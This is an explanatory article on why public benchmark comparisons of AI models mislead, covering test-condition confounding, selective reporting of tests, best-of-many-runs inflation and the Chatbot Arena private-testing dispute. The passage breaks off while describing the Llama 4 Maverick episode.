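# Selectivity and confounding in comparisons of AI models from public benchmarks

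## What is being compared when two AI models' benchmark scores are set side by side?

Claims that one AI model is more capable or safer than another usually rest on public benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers publish scores when they release a model, independent testers publish their own, and journalists, analysts and rival developers gather the numbers into tables. Such a table can mislead even when every number is correct, because whoever made it chose which tests, model versions and rivals to show, the models may have been tested under different conditions, and part of any gap between scores is due to chance.

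Many people act on these tables. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes social scientists choosing among thousands of models, often with benchmarks as their preferred guide. Governments both read and produce comparisons. Nine countries and the European Union run a joint network on AI measurement, and its guide for outside testers, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), lists comparing the capabilities of different models as one possible purpose of an evaluation. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI called the model state-of-the-art in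 six fields, a claim that compares it with every rival.

### What goes into a score

GPQA-Diamond, a widely used benchmark, consists of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions, or items, in biology, chemistry and physics. A tester gives the model every item, checks its answers against a key and reports the share correct, often after several attempts at each item. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses the terms of educational testing, calling the model a test taker and the result a test score. The comparison with an exam is useful up to a point, but models are often given different questions or tested under different conditions, whereas exam candidates normally take the same paper under the same conditions.

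The harness, which many sources call a "scaffold", is the software between the test item and the model. For GPQA-Diamond, it is little more than a few settings and an instruction wrapped around the question. Even so, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, found that four popular code libraries word the instruction differently. Their default temperatures, which control the randomness of a model's output, range from 0 to 1. The harness does far more when a task takes many steps, such as repairing a fault in a large program. According to Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, it assembles the text the model sees, passes on the model's requests to use tools, checks the outputs, and controls when to retry or stop. Changing the harness alone can move a score on such tasks by ten points or more.

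The harness is one part of the testing conditions, which are everything about a test run except the model and the items. The others include reasoning effort (how long the model works before it answers), the token budget (how much text it may read and write), the company that hosts the model, any safeguards and the scoring. Scoring can change which model ranks first. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) describes a benchmark of web agents on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first when human experts were the judges, and GPT-4o ranked first when a smaller AI model was the judge. Sometimes even the items differ. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, because of trouble with the infrastructure.

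### Three ways to assemble a table

One tester can run every model, as Artificial Analysis does. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists common settings for all models, including a temperature of 0 for models that answer directly and 0.6 for models that reason first. The company makes an exception where a model's developer recommends another temperature, so even using "the same settings" involves a judgement. NIST started a programme in July 2026 that goes further. It will test leading models on data that developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

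Having the same tester run both models removes many differences, but not all. Epoch AI found that hosting companies served a newly released open model noticeably worse than an established one, so identical code could still put the newer model at a disadvantage. Who runs the tests also matters. Researchers who propose a new method normally test the old one as well. Stoltz and colleagues cite a re-examination of seven papers on improving models' reasoning, which did not find the claimed gains because the papers had reported scores for the original models well below those already on record.

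Sometimes each developer reports its own model's score and a third party puts the scores side by side. The trade publication R&D World did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It called the two effectively tied on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, at about 82% and 82.7%. Anthropic had also published a score of 92.1% on version 2.1, which would have given its model a lead of about nine points. R&D World set that figure aside as not a matched comparison and took it as a sign of how much the choice of harness and time limit matters.

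Most launch tables mix the two methods. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) is unusually open about where its scores came from. Google ran its own model on most of the tests and by default took rivals' scores from the rivals' own reports. The scores for ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, came from the organisation behind that benchmark. For several olympiad and programming contests, Google found no published scores and ran the rivals itself, using a Gemini model to judge the answers in the physics and chemistry olympiads. It left out some results for Claude Opus 4.6 because the model returned empty responses, and one for GPT-5.2 because of timeouts. A single chart can contain four kinds of score and some gaps, and readers can tell them apart only from the notes. Such notes do not always exist. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI prices that draws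 on 64 benchmarks, records who produced the scores for each benchmark, but labels some of them only "unattributed".

Epoch AI checked whether self-reported scores run high on GPQA-Diamond by comparing the published score of one leading model from each of eight developers with its own runs. It found no significant difference for any of them, but its standard errors ran from 2 to 3.2 points, so it would have missed inflation of less than about four points. Seven of the eight published figures came from the developers themselves, and six of those seven were higher than Epoch's, by 0.4 to 2.8 points. Gross inflation does not seem to be the norm on this benchmark. But GPQA-Diamond is a simple test with a small harness, and two honest developers can still produce scores that are not directly comparable.

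### What the score is supposed to estimate

Whether a difference between two scores matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Statisticians call the exact quantity that a score should estimate the estimand, and a full statement of it includes the population of tasks and the conditions. Huang gives the example of two leading submissions to SWE-bench Verified with success rates of 79.2% and 78.8%, or 396 and 394 of the 500 problems. The first submission solved more of these problems, but the order may change if each of the software projects behind them counts equally, which is a different estimand. Huang would declare a winner only if the reweighted gap reached two points and its uncertainty interval excluded zero.

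NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the benchmark) and generalized accuracy (performance on the wider set of similar questions). The same percentage can estimate either, but the estimate is less certain for generalized accuracy because a different sample of questions might have favored the other model. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

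The estimand must also specify whether the score is for a model alone or for a model and its harness together. A firm that buys a coding assistant gets both, and may reasonably want the score of the pair. A researcher who asks whether a new training method produced a better model wants to exclude the harness's effect. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) treats variation between harnesses as part of what is measured in the buyer's case, and recommends testing the same models across several harnesses in the researcher's. Most public tables list results by model name, which encourages readers to compare the models alone, even though the numbers often support only a comparison of model-harness pairs.

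### Splitting a lead into a model part and a conditions part

A little algebra makes the problem exact. Let S(M, c) be the score that model M would average over many runs of a benchmark under testing conditions c. A table shows model A tested under conditions c1 and model B tested under conditions c2. Add and subtract S(B, c1), the score B would get under A's conditions, and the visible gap splits in two:

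S(A, c1) − S(B, c2) = [S(A, c1) − S(B, c1)] + [S(B, c1) − S(B, c2)]

The bracket containing both models is the model difference, measured under c1. The bracket containing only B is the conditions difference, which is how much B's score would rise if B were tested under A's conditions instead of its own.

In an invented example, model A scores 72 under conditions c1 and model B scores 68 under conditions c2, so A seems to lead by 4 points. If B would score 75 under c1, the model difference is 72 − 75 = −3 and the conditions difference is 75 − 68 = +7, which add up to the apparent lead of 4. If B would still score 68 under c1, A's lead of 4 is real. The published scores are the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, somebody has to run B under c1 or find a tester who has.

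One could just as well rerun A under B's conditions, and the answer need not agree. Suppose A would score 70 under c2:

| | Conditions c1 | Conditions c2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 | 70 |
| Model B | 75 | 68 |

B is ahead by 3 points under c1, and A is ahead by 2 under c2. Moving from c2 to c1 raises B's score by 7 points and A's by only 2. Statisticians call this an interaction, and when it is large enough to reverse the order, we can say which model is better only for specified conditions. Zhang and colleagues give a reason to expect interactions, which is that a harness that makes the model check its own work should help an overconfident model more than a cautious one. They also point out that a test with one common harness gives a clear ranking only for that harness.

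In 2024 OpenAI announced GPT-4o with a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions, compared with 86.8% for Claude 3 Opus. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan points out that GPT-4o had written out its reasoning before answering, while the other models had not. Tested in the same way as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Of its apparent 1.9-point lead over Claude, 0.4 points therefore came from the difference between the models and 1.5 from the difference in test conditions. OpenAI's caption disclosed the method used for GPT-4o but obscured the fact that the other models had not used it.

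Not every condition has to be identical. NAAIMES separates the scoring of outputs, which should always be the same for all models, from the way the models produce them. A prompt that happens to work badly for one model reveals little about what that model can do, so a tester who wants each model's best performance may adapt the prompts. In the notation above, c then stands for a rule such as "the best prompt found with equal effort", which the tester must apply to both models.

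### Selection, confounding and chance

Differences in testing conditions confound the comparison. A confounder is anything other than the quality being studied that differs between the two tests or the two models and changes the score. Harness and reasoning effort are obvious examples. Another is a model's earlier practice on the benchmark's own questions, which identical testing conditions do not remove. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) finds that the harness also changes safety scores, by amounts that vary from one benchmark to another.

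Chance is the difference between S(M, c), an average over many runs, and the score a tester happens to get. A model may answer the same item differently on a second attempt, and a different sample of items would have given a different score. The effects of chance and of test conditions are easy to confuse. When Epoch AI ran the model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with various prompts and temperatures, the averages ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with nothing changed varied about as much.

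Selection affects which results reach the reader. Chan noticed that the GPT-4o announcement covered six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had reported for Claude 3. He wondered whether GPT-4o did worse on the other four but could not tell, as is usually the case when a table omits results. Selection can also affect which model versions, rival models and repeated runs are reported.

Chance, confounding and selective reporting need different remedies. Using more items and more runs reduces chance error but not the other two problems. In the invented case above, testing B on a million items under c2 would only confirm that it scores 68 under those conditions. Rerunning B under A's conditions removes that confounder but doesn't correct for unpublished results.

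A last invented example combines selection and confounding but leaves out chance. Models A and B have both been run on five benchmarks under the same conditions, c1, but nobody has published B's results from those runs. A's developer publishes a table covering three of the benchmarks. For B, it copies the scores reported by B's developer, which used a simpler harness for software repair and lower reasoning effort for science.

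| Benchmark | A under c1 | B under c1 | B in the printed table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual questions | 88 | 85 | 85 |
| Software repair | 72 | 75 | 68 |
| Science questions | 83 | 86 | 81 |
| Competition mathematics | 76 | 82 | left out |
| Web research | 61 | 72 | left out |

In the printed table, A wins all three benchmarks and averages 81 to B's 78. All six scores are correct, but under common conditions B wins four benchmarks out of five and averages 80 to A's 76. Leaving out mathematics and web research cuts B's average lead from 4 points to 1, so selection shifts the comparison 3 points in A's favor. Taking B's scores from its developer lowers B's average on the remaining three benchmarks from 82 to 78, which adds 4 points of confounding. Together, these effects turn A's 4-point deficit into the printed 3-point lead. They are the same size whether A's developer dropped the two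 benchmarks to hide them or because B's servers kept timing out.

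## How does the choice of tests decide which model looks better?

Developers choose which benchmark results to report when they announce a new model. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined the announcements of 139 models released in 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Announcements for 112 of these models cited at least one benchmark, and together they cited 231 different ones. Of those 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in the announcement of only one model.

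The most common benchmark, a mathematics contest called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the tenth most common appeared in 24.5%. If developers chose benchmarks independently, two announcements picked at random would both include AIME 2025 about 22% of the time and both include the tenth benchmark about 6% of the time. Someone comparing two new models from their developers' own figures will often find few tests in common, and then has to rely on the scores each developer chose to publish for rival models.

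Developers also disagree about what a test measures. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming tasks that its creators present as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that cite it do the same. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under reasoning, while xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" between releases. Two tables can therefore use different tests for reasoning.

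These counts probably understate how much the tests used for rival models overlap. The sample includes generators of images, audio and video, which would not be given the same tests as a coding assistant. Each benchmark also counts once however many developers use it, so a test mentioned in one minor release counts as much as AIME 2025. Another 28.1% of the benchmarks came out in 2025 itself, so developers had little time to adopt them. Baack and colleagues have only one year of data, so they cannot show whether the fragmentation is getting worse. One author sorted the benchmarks into subject categories and the co-authors reviewed the results, but the counts of who used which benchmarks do not depend on those categories.

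The study also leaves out model cards, the technical documents that developers publish alongside a model. This matters most for safety, because developers usually report results on bias, harmful behaviour and resistance to attack only in model cards. None of the 231 benchmarks tests for these, so readers cannot compare the safety of two models from their launch announcements.

### Picking six tests out of fifteen

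Suppose models A and B are equally good on average, and the gap between their scores on each of 15 tests is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3 points. A's developer runs all 15 tests and prints the six that favour A most. The table will usually show A winning every test. On average, A's leads on those six will range from about 5.2 points down to 1.0, with a mean of 2.7, while A trails by a mean of 1.8 points on the nine unprinted tests. B's developer could use the same results to show B ahead by 2.7 points on average, by printing the six tests that favour B most.

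The apparent lead shrinks as the developer prints more results, but slowly:

| Tests printed, out of 15 | A's average apparent lead |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3.9 points |
| 6 | 2.7 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points |
| 12 | 1.0 point |
| 15 | 0 |

Dropping the three worst results is enough to create a one-point lead. If A were really 2 points worse than B, its best six tests would still put it ahead by about three-quarters of a point. A significance test on the printed results does not correct for this selection. Picking the best results also reduces their spread, so someone who treated the six leads as a random sample would calculate a standard error of about 0.6 points and call the lead clearly significant.

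In practice, developers have less freedom than this because buyers and reviewers expect to see certain tests. Chan observed in 2024 that leading developers rarely left out standard benchmarks like MMLU. If three of the six reported tests are required and the developer chooses the other three, the false lead in the example falls from 2.7 points to about 1.8. The same arithmetic applies when a developer chooses among versions of a model instead of tests.

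Researchers in older branches of machine learning have selected real datasets to favour one method, to show how easy this is. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) presents a deliberately worthless method for classifying time series and reports only twenty datasets, on all of which the method beats the baseline. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) compares two standard algorithms on 66 datasets. Gradient boosting does better on average, but a selective reporter could still make logistic regression look better. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) finds that selection can considerably distort comparisons of forecasting models, even as the number of reported datasets grows. All three papers concern small, specialised methods and a reporter who sets out to mislead. They show how much selection can distort a comparison, but they are not evidence of how selectively AI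 developers report their results.

### What a missing score tells the reader

If developers publish good results more readily than bad ones, a missing result is some evidence that the model did badly. That evidence is weaker when results are often missing for other reasons.

Suppose a reader thinks that model A is equally likely to win or lose a test against model B, and that A's developer publishes 90% of its wins and 50% of its losses. If the result is missing, the probability that A lost rises from 50% to 83%. If the developer instead left out half of all tests whatever the result, and applied those rates only to the other half, the probability would be 58%. These numbers are invented, and readers of a real table don't know the true ones. This is why Chan could only wonder about the four benchmarks missing from the GPT-4o announcement. Statistical models can estimate missing scores, but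 only by assuming something about why they are missing.

There are often innocent reasons for dropping a test, such as nearly every new model now getting close to full marks. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes how a benchmark is launched and heavily used until the field regards it as solved and moves on, often to a harder version. The field moved on from SQuAD, a reading test, after models matched human scores.

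Cost is another reason for gaps in tables of results. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites prices of over $2,829 for one run of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, on leading models, and $26,000 for testing GPT-6 Astra at its most efficient setting on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. I doubt that these costs explain many gaps in the largest companies' tables, but they can easily stop a small developer from running a test, or an outsider from filling the gaps.

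Some tests don't suit every model. A model that reads only text cannot take MMMU, a benchmark of questions that include images. MMMU is the second most popular benchmark among Western developers and the 30th among Chinese ones in Baack and colleagues' data.

Doubts about a test's quality seem a weaker excuse for leaving it out of a comparison. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, and estimated that published research contradicts the answers to about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to Baack and colleagues, more than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in 2025 came after that review.

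A reader can narrow down why a test is missing by checking the developer's previous announcement. If the test appeared there, and rivals still report it with scores well below the maximum, then the developer probably didn't drop it for being saturated or irrelevant. A bad result becomes more likely, though a technical failure during the test would also leave the score missing.

### The mixture of questions inside a benchmark

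Reporting results on every benchmark would not show which model is better, because each benchmark is itself a selection of questions. Suppose model A trails model B by 10 points on questions about the humanities and social sciences and leads by 8 points on everything else. A would score 3.5 points higher than B on a benchmark where the humanities and social sciences make up 25% of the questions, but 1.9 points lower on one where they make up 55%.

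Real benchmarks differ by about this much in their mix of subjects. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks. A language model labelled each question by subject and required skill. The humanities and social sciences make up 25.5% of the questions in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public put questions to models and vote on the answers, and more than half of those in MMLU. People use both benchmarks to measure general ability.

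BenchHub then tested 15 models whose weights are public. Of the 105 pairs of models, 31 (29.5%) changed order between the ranking on science questions and the ranking on questions about art and sports. Some of these reversals must be chance, since nearly tied models will swap places on almost any new set of questions. But models with similar overall scores often had different strengths. Among pairs whose overall scores were within 5 points of each other, the median overall gap was 1.24 points, while the median gap within individual subjects was 4.70.

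In another experiment, they drew sets of 1,000 questions in four ways, 100 times each: at random, balanced by subject, in the proportions of Chatbot Arena, and in those of a benchmark called MixEval. The average model's score in English varied by 3.39 points depending on the method. That figure overstates the effect on comparisons, because an easier mixture raises every model's score. But the rankings also changed. Comparing each model's typical rank under every pair of methods showed a significant difference in 53.3% of cases. None of the 15 models is a leading commercial one, and the labelling model gets the subject right about 87% of the time, so these figures are a rough guide to what would happen with the models in a launch table.

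Chan gives an example from an actual launch, in which Google's PaLM scored 69.6% on MMLU and OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored 65%. PaLM was ahead in most subjects, but the OpenAI model was substantially better at coding and mathematics, so a programmer who chose by overall score would have picked the weaker model for their work.

Large leads hold up much better than small ones when the mix of questions changes. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) rescored models on questions that showed little sign of favouring particular model families, while keeping the balance of topics and difficulty the same. The overall rankings on five benchmarks barely changed, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.95, where 1 means an identical order. But on four of the five, between 30.9% and 47.1% of the pairs from different families that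 had been within one point of each other changed places. Random changes to the questions also reversed many of these pairs, but the share was 16.9 to 28.6 percentage points lower. On the fifth benchmark, the rescoring reversed no more pairs than random changes did. No family had a consistent advantage across benchmarks, so a reader cannot correct for the effect by deducting a fixed amount from the score of every Google model, for example.

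### The benchmark lottery

In 2021, Dehghani and colleagues at Google proposed that a method has to win a "benchmark lottery" to be regarded as superior, because the choice of tests can determine which method ranks first. They took the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks, and averaged them over every possible set of four tasks. The 70 possible sets produced six different winners, and the order of the top three changed far more often than the winner did.

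The choice of tasks also affects model rankings in other fields. On a suite of 19 image tasks, the rankings of 32 models on individual tasks had an average correlation of only about 0.60 with the overall ranking, and for some tasks the correlation was negative. On Long Range Arena, a suite for models that process long inputs, the model with the best average did not come first on any individual task. Removing the path-finding tasks put a different model first overall, and removing a task on nested lists instead put a third model first.

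The ranking also depends on how the scores are combined. On a suite of 46 Atari games, some models score orders of magnitude above human players on a few games, and those games dominate the mean. Many researchers therefore report the median, which can rank the models differently. When a launch table gives no overall score, readers have to combine the scores themselves, and they will probably average the rows by eye.

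The rankings are less unstable than six winners from 70 choices of tests might suggest, because many of the 55 models were variants of one design with similar scores. The analysis also does not separate the effect of the tasks from chance in the scores. A short list of tests need not mislead. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) treats the choice of tests as an optimisation problem, where the aim is to find a small set that ranks models in the same order as a large one. A developer could do something similar to produce a short and fair table.

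The part of Dehghani and colleagues' 2021 argument most relevant to launch tables seems to be about who chooses the tests. In language research at that time, reviewers expected everyone to report results on the same suite, GLUE. This limited cherry-picking, but it favored models that happened to suit GLUE, where seven of the eight tasks involve relating two or more pieces of text. In fields without an agreed suite, such as recommender systems, researchers could choose tests to fit their models, which Dehghani and colleagues call "rigging the lottery". Launch announcements look more like recommender systems research than language research in this respect, because 63.2% of the benchmarks are each used by only one developer.

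### Relevance or flattery?

Developers can reasonably defend choosing tests for particular uses, because customers want to know how a model will do on their own work, and an average over all tests may be little help. In the BenchHub experiments, a different model came first on questions assembled for a legal chatbot than on a balanced set, and the top five changed in every application tested. A company that sells to lawyers is therefore right to put legal tests at the top of its table. But choosing which customers a model is for can also determine which model comes first.

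Benchmarks that a developer builds for itself are the hardest to judge. Baack and colleagues count 36 that developers wholly or partly created and then used on their own models; OpenAI highlighted ten of them. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues point out that Anthropic used its own BioMysteryBench to present Claude Fable 5. In such cases the developer chooses both the questions and whether to publish the result, though it may well know better than anyone what its users need.

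One way to limit freedom in choosing tests is to count only those that several developers have chosen. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) draws on the benchmark tables in five release reports, including those for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and keeps only the benchmarks that at least two of the reports cite. Applying this rule to all the announcements of 2025 would discard nearly two-thirds of the benchmarks, including any specialised test that met some customers' needs. The rule also doesn't help when two developers favour the same tests because their models share the same strengths.

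*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tests for selective reporting by estimating each model's capability twice, once from benchmarks that at least one of eight leading developers had reported and once from benchmarks that none of them had. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were higher by 0.12 units on average, or about two and a half months of progress at the rate the paper measures. Random splits of the benchmarks gave a gap that large between 10% and 37% of the time, depending on which benchmark was used to set the scale, so the difference could easily be chance.

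This is evidence against a large general inflation, but the test would miss the kind of selection that matters most for comparisons, because it counts a benchmark as reported for every model if any of the eight developers reported it. If OpenAI reported only the benchmarks that GPT wins and Anthropic only those that Claude wins, both sets would go into the same group and the two biases would largely cancel. The test could also miss a modest effect because it includes only 9 reported and 10 unreported benchmarks.

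Comparing the tests each developer reports with the ones it omits would be more direct, but a gap in the results would not prove that the developer chose tests to make its model look good. A company that sells to programmers trains its model to program, so the model tends to beat others on the tests its customers care about. We would therefore expect it to do better on the reported tests even if the company chose them only for their relevance to customers.

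Choosing tests for their relevance and choosing them for their results lead to different predictions within a single field. Suppose twelve coding tests are equally relevant to programmers, a company publishes results for four, and its model leads a rival by an average of 3 points across all twelve. If the company chose by relevance, the average lead should be about 3 points on both the published and the omitted tests. If it picked its best four, and the leads vary across tests with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average lead would be about 6.1 points on the published tests and 1.5 on the others. Four tests can be chosen from twelve in 495 ways, so a company that chose without looking at the results would have a 1 in 495 chance of picking exactly its best four.

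Developers could also settle the question themselves by naming their tests before they have any results and still reporting those tests when their next model loses. For announcements already made, outsiders would need to know which benchmarks each model's announcement cited, which Baack and colleagues' public dataset records. They would also need scores for the tests that each developer left out. Those scores are hardest to find for expensive benchmarks and for the many that only one developer has ever used.

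## What happens when a developer submits only its best version or best run?

Even on a test that everyone reports, a developer can choose which of its own scores to publish. Late in development it usually has several versions of a model that differ slightly in their final training, and it can run each version on the test more than once. The highest of these scores tends to be too high, even if every run was fair.

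Suppose N versions are equally good, and each score is the true score plus independent noise drawn from a bell curve. If F(x) is the probability that one score falls below x, the probability that all N do is F(x) multiplied by itself N times, which is smaller. The highest score is therefore more likely than any single score to lie above x, whatever x is. On average it exceeds the true score by this much:

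| Versions or runs (N) | Average excess of the highest score, in standard deviations of the noise |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

If a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs overstates it by 3.1 points on average. The noise that counts here is only the part that differs between runs. When every run uses the same questions, a lucky set of questions raises all the scores equally and does not help the best one stand out. (Giving a model several attempts at each question is a different practice.)

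### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

The best-documented case of this selection comes from the public voting site Chatbot Arena, where voters choose between two anonymous models' answers. The site opened in May 2023, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. By March 2024 its founders at LMSYS had collected over 800,000 votes on more than 90 models (LMSYS, 2024). *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) reports that people publicly discuss rating gaps of only 5 to 20 points.

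Arena calculates its ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players in sports. Each model has a rating R, and the probability that voters prefer A to B depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 10 points means winning about 51.4% of votes, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64%. The software chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models can be compared without a direct matchup if they have faced the same opponents. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A's rating will be 200 points above C's, which predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time.

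More votes make a rating more precise. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) puts the standard error for evenly matched models at about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. Using this formula and the table above, we can estimate that a developer that tests 20 equally good versions on 3,000 votes each and publishes the best will gain about 12 points from noise on average. A rival that submits only once, with a model that is really 10 points better, will on average end up slightly behind.

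### Private testing before Llama 4

Many of the researchers who wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion* work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of those models to voters less often than its commercial rivals. In discussions with the organisers, they learned that some developers were testing several unreleased versions at once under code names.

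To count these versions, they collected 5,864 pairings from the site between January and March 2025 and asked each model who had made it. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Another 16 versions on a separate leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43. These counts are approximate, because models can be wrong about who made them and 14 gave no usable answer. The counts also cover only one short period, when Meta was about to release its Llama 4 models.

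The private scores were not released, so Singh and colleagues could not measure how much Meta gained from choosing among its versions. Instead, they estimated the possible gain with a simulation. When the paper was first published in April 2025, it reported that testing 10 versions raised the best simulated score by about 100 points. The revised text reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, although a summary box still gives the old figure.

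In a live experiment, Cohere submitted two identical copies of its small Aya-Vision-8B model without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Cohere then submitted two slightly different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Chance would produce the first result. Each score had a margin of error of about ±21 points. If that is a 95% interval, the scores of two identical models would differ by 12 points on average, and by 17 or more about a quarter of the time. The experiment therefore shows that noise can move a model several places, but not that Arena treated the copies differently. The 38-point gap between the larger models is a little over two standard errors, so at least part of it is probably real.

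### A better version or a luckier one?

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the 100-point figure. LMArena ran its own simulation and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the original simulation never used the Bradley-Terry model and only drew numbers from bell curves whose spread the researchers had picked. The revised paper describes a simulation that generates votes and fits that model to them, but its results still depend on how much the researchers assume the versions differ.

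Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree much less about the effect of noise than it appears from their headline numbers. For 50 identical versions and 3,000 votes, Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of 17.7 points. Their approximation overestimates the gain when there are few versions, and the exact average for a normal distribution is 14.3 points, not far from LMArena's 11. Nearly all the larger gains in the paper come from assuming that some versions really are better than others.

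The top-scoring version is likely to be both better than average and lucky. If both true ratings and noise follow bell curves, the share of its lead that is real equals the variance of the true ratings divided by the variance of the measured ones. For 20 versions with 3,000 votes each, this gives:

| Standard deviation of true ratings | Average lead of the top-scoring version | Real part | Part due to noise |
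|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 11.8 | 0 | 11.8 |
| 5 points | 15.1 | 5.8 | 9.3 |
| 20 points | 39.2 | 35.6 | 3.6 |

A rerun separates the two parts. The developer collects fresh votes for its winner and calculates a new rating from those votes alone. In the top row of the table, the winner should fall back to the average of all 20 versions. In the bottom row, it should still be about 36 points ahead. With 3,000 votes, the rerun's noise is about 12 points either way, small enough to distinguish these two cases easily. Confirming the 5.8-point real lead in the middle row would take about 20,000 votes. The developer also has to publish the rerun whatever the result, because otherwise it is choosing the best of several runs again.

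LMArena argues that real gains are not a problem, since benchmarks are partly meant to help developers find their best model. This argument works for someone choosing between products, provided the developer releases the winning version. It works less well for someone who wants to know which company has the better training method, because they would be comparing the best of 27 attempts from one company with a single attempt from another. The version that Arena's voters like best also may not be the best at other tasks.

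### What the reply leaves standing

LMArena also denies favouring large companies. It says that any developer may test as many versions as LMArena has room for, and that large developers submit more because they build more. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues saw no private models from academic laboratories and inferred that only some developers knew about the option. But academic groups may have had fewer versions to test.

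They had called private testing an unstated policy. LMArena answers that its rules on unreleased models have been public since March 1, 2024, though it promised that a future version would state explicitly that every developer may test several such models. LMArena's *two year celebration* reports over 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models by the site's second anniversary.

Private tests also give a developer examples of what Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model with different amounts of Arena data. Increasing Arena data from none to 70% of the training mixture raised the model's win rate against a Llama model from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 questions taken from Arena. Scores on MMLU barely changed. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard is a fixed test judged by an AI model, so the result does not show that ratings from human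 voters would rise as much. Even with that limit, the experiment gives developers a reason to want the data.

In its reply, LMArena does not dispute the count of 27 Meta versions. It confirms that developers may test several versions privately and that it publishes results only for models available to the public. This is enough to produce the selection effect, which LMArena itself estimates at 11 points. That is much less than 100, but it is within the range of score gaps that people discuss.

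Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score and to limit private testing, perhaps to three versions at a time. Arena has done neither. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still lets developers test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version during testing. But once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test or hold back the score.

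The main change is to the rule on fresh votes. In its 2025 reply, LMArena promised that if more than ten versions had been tested in parallel, it would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Under the current policy, it marks the score of any model first tested anonymously as preliminary until the model has "enough fresh votes", without specifying how many.

How much this helps depends on whether the old votes still count toward the rating. If a developer tests 27 equally good versions on 3,000 votes each, the winner's rating will be about 12.7 points too high. A rating based only on votes cast after release would not have this bias. If Arena instead pools 2,000 new votes with the 3,000 old ones, about 7.6 points of inflation will remain. LMArena says the bias fades as votes accumulate, which suggests that it pools them. If so, some inflation could remain after the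 "preliminary" label is removed.

### Llama 4 Maverick

A fresh test of the winning version does not show how well the released model performs if the developer releases a different version. In April 2025, a Meta model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental reached second place on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many people assumed it was the model Meta had just released. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users soon noticed that the public version did not give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen.

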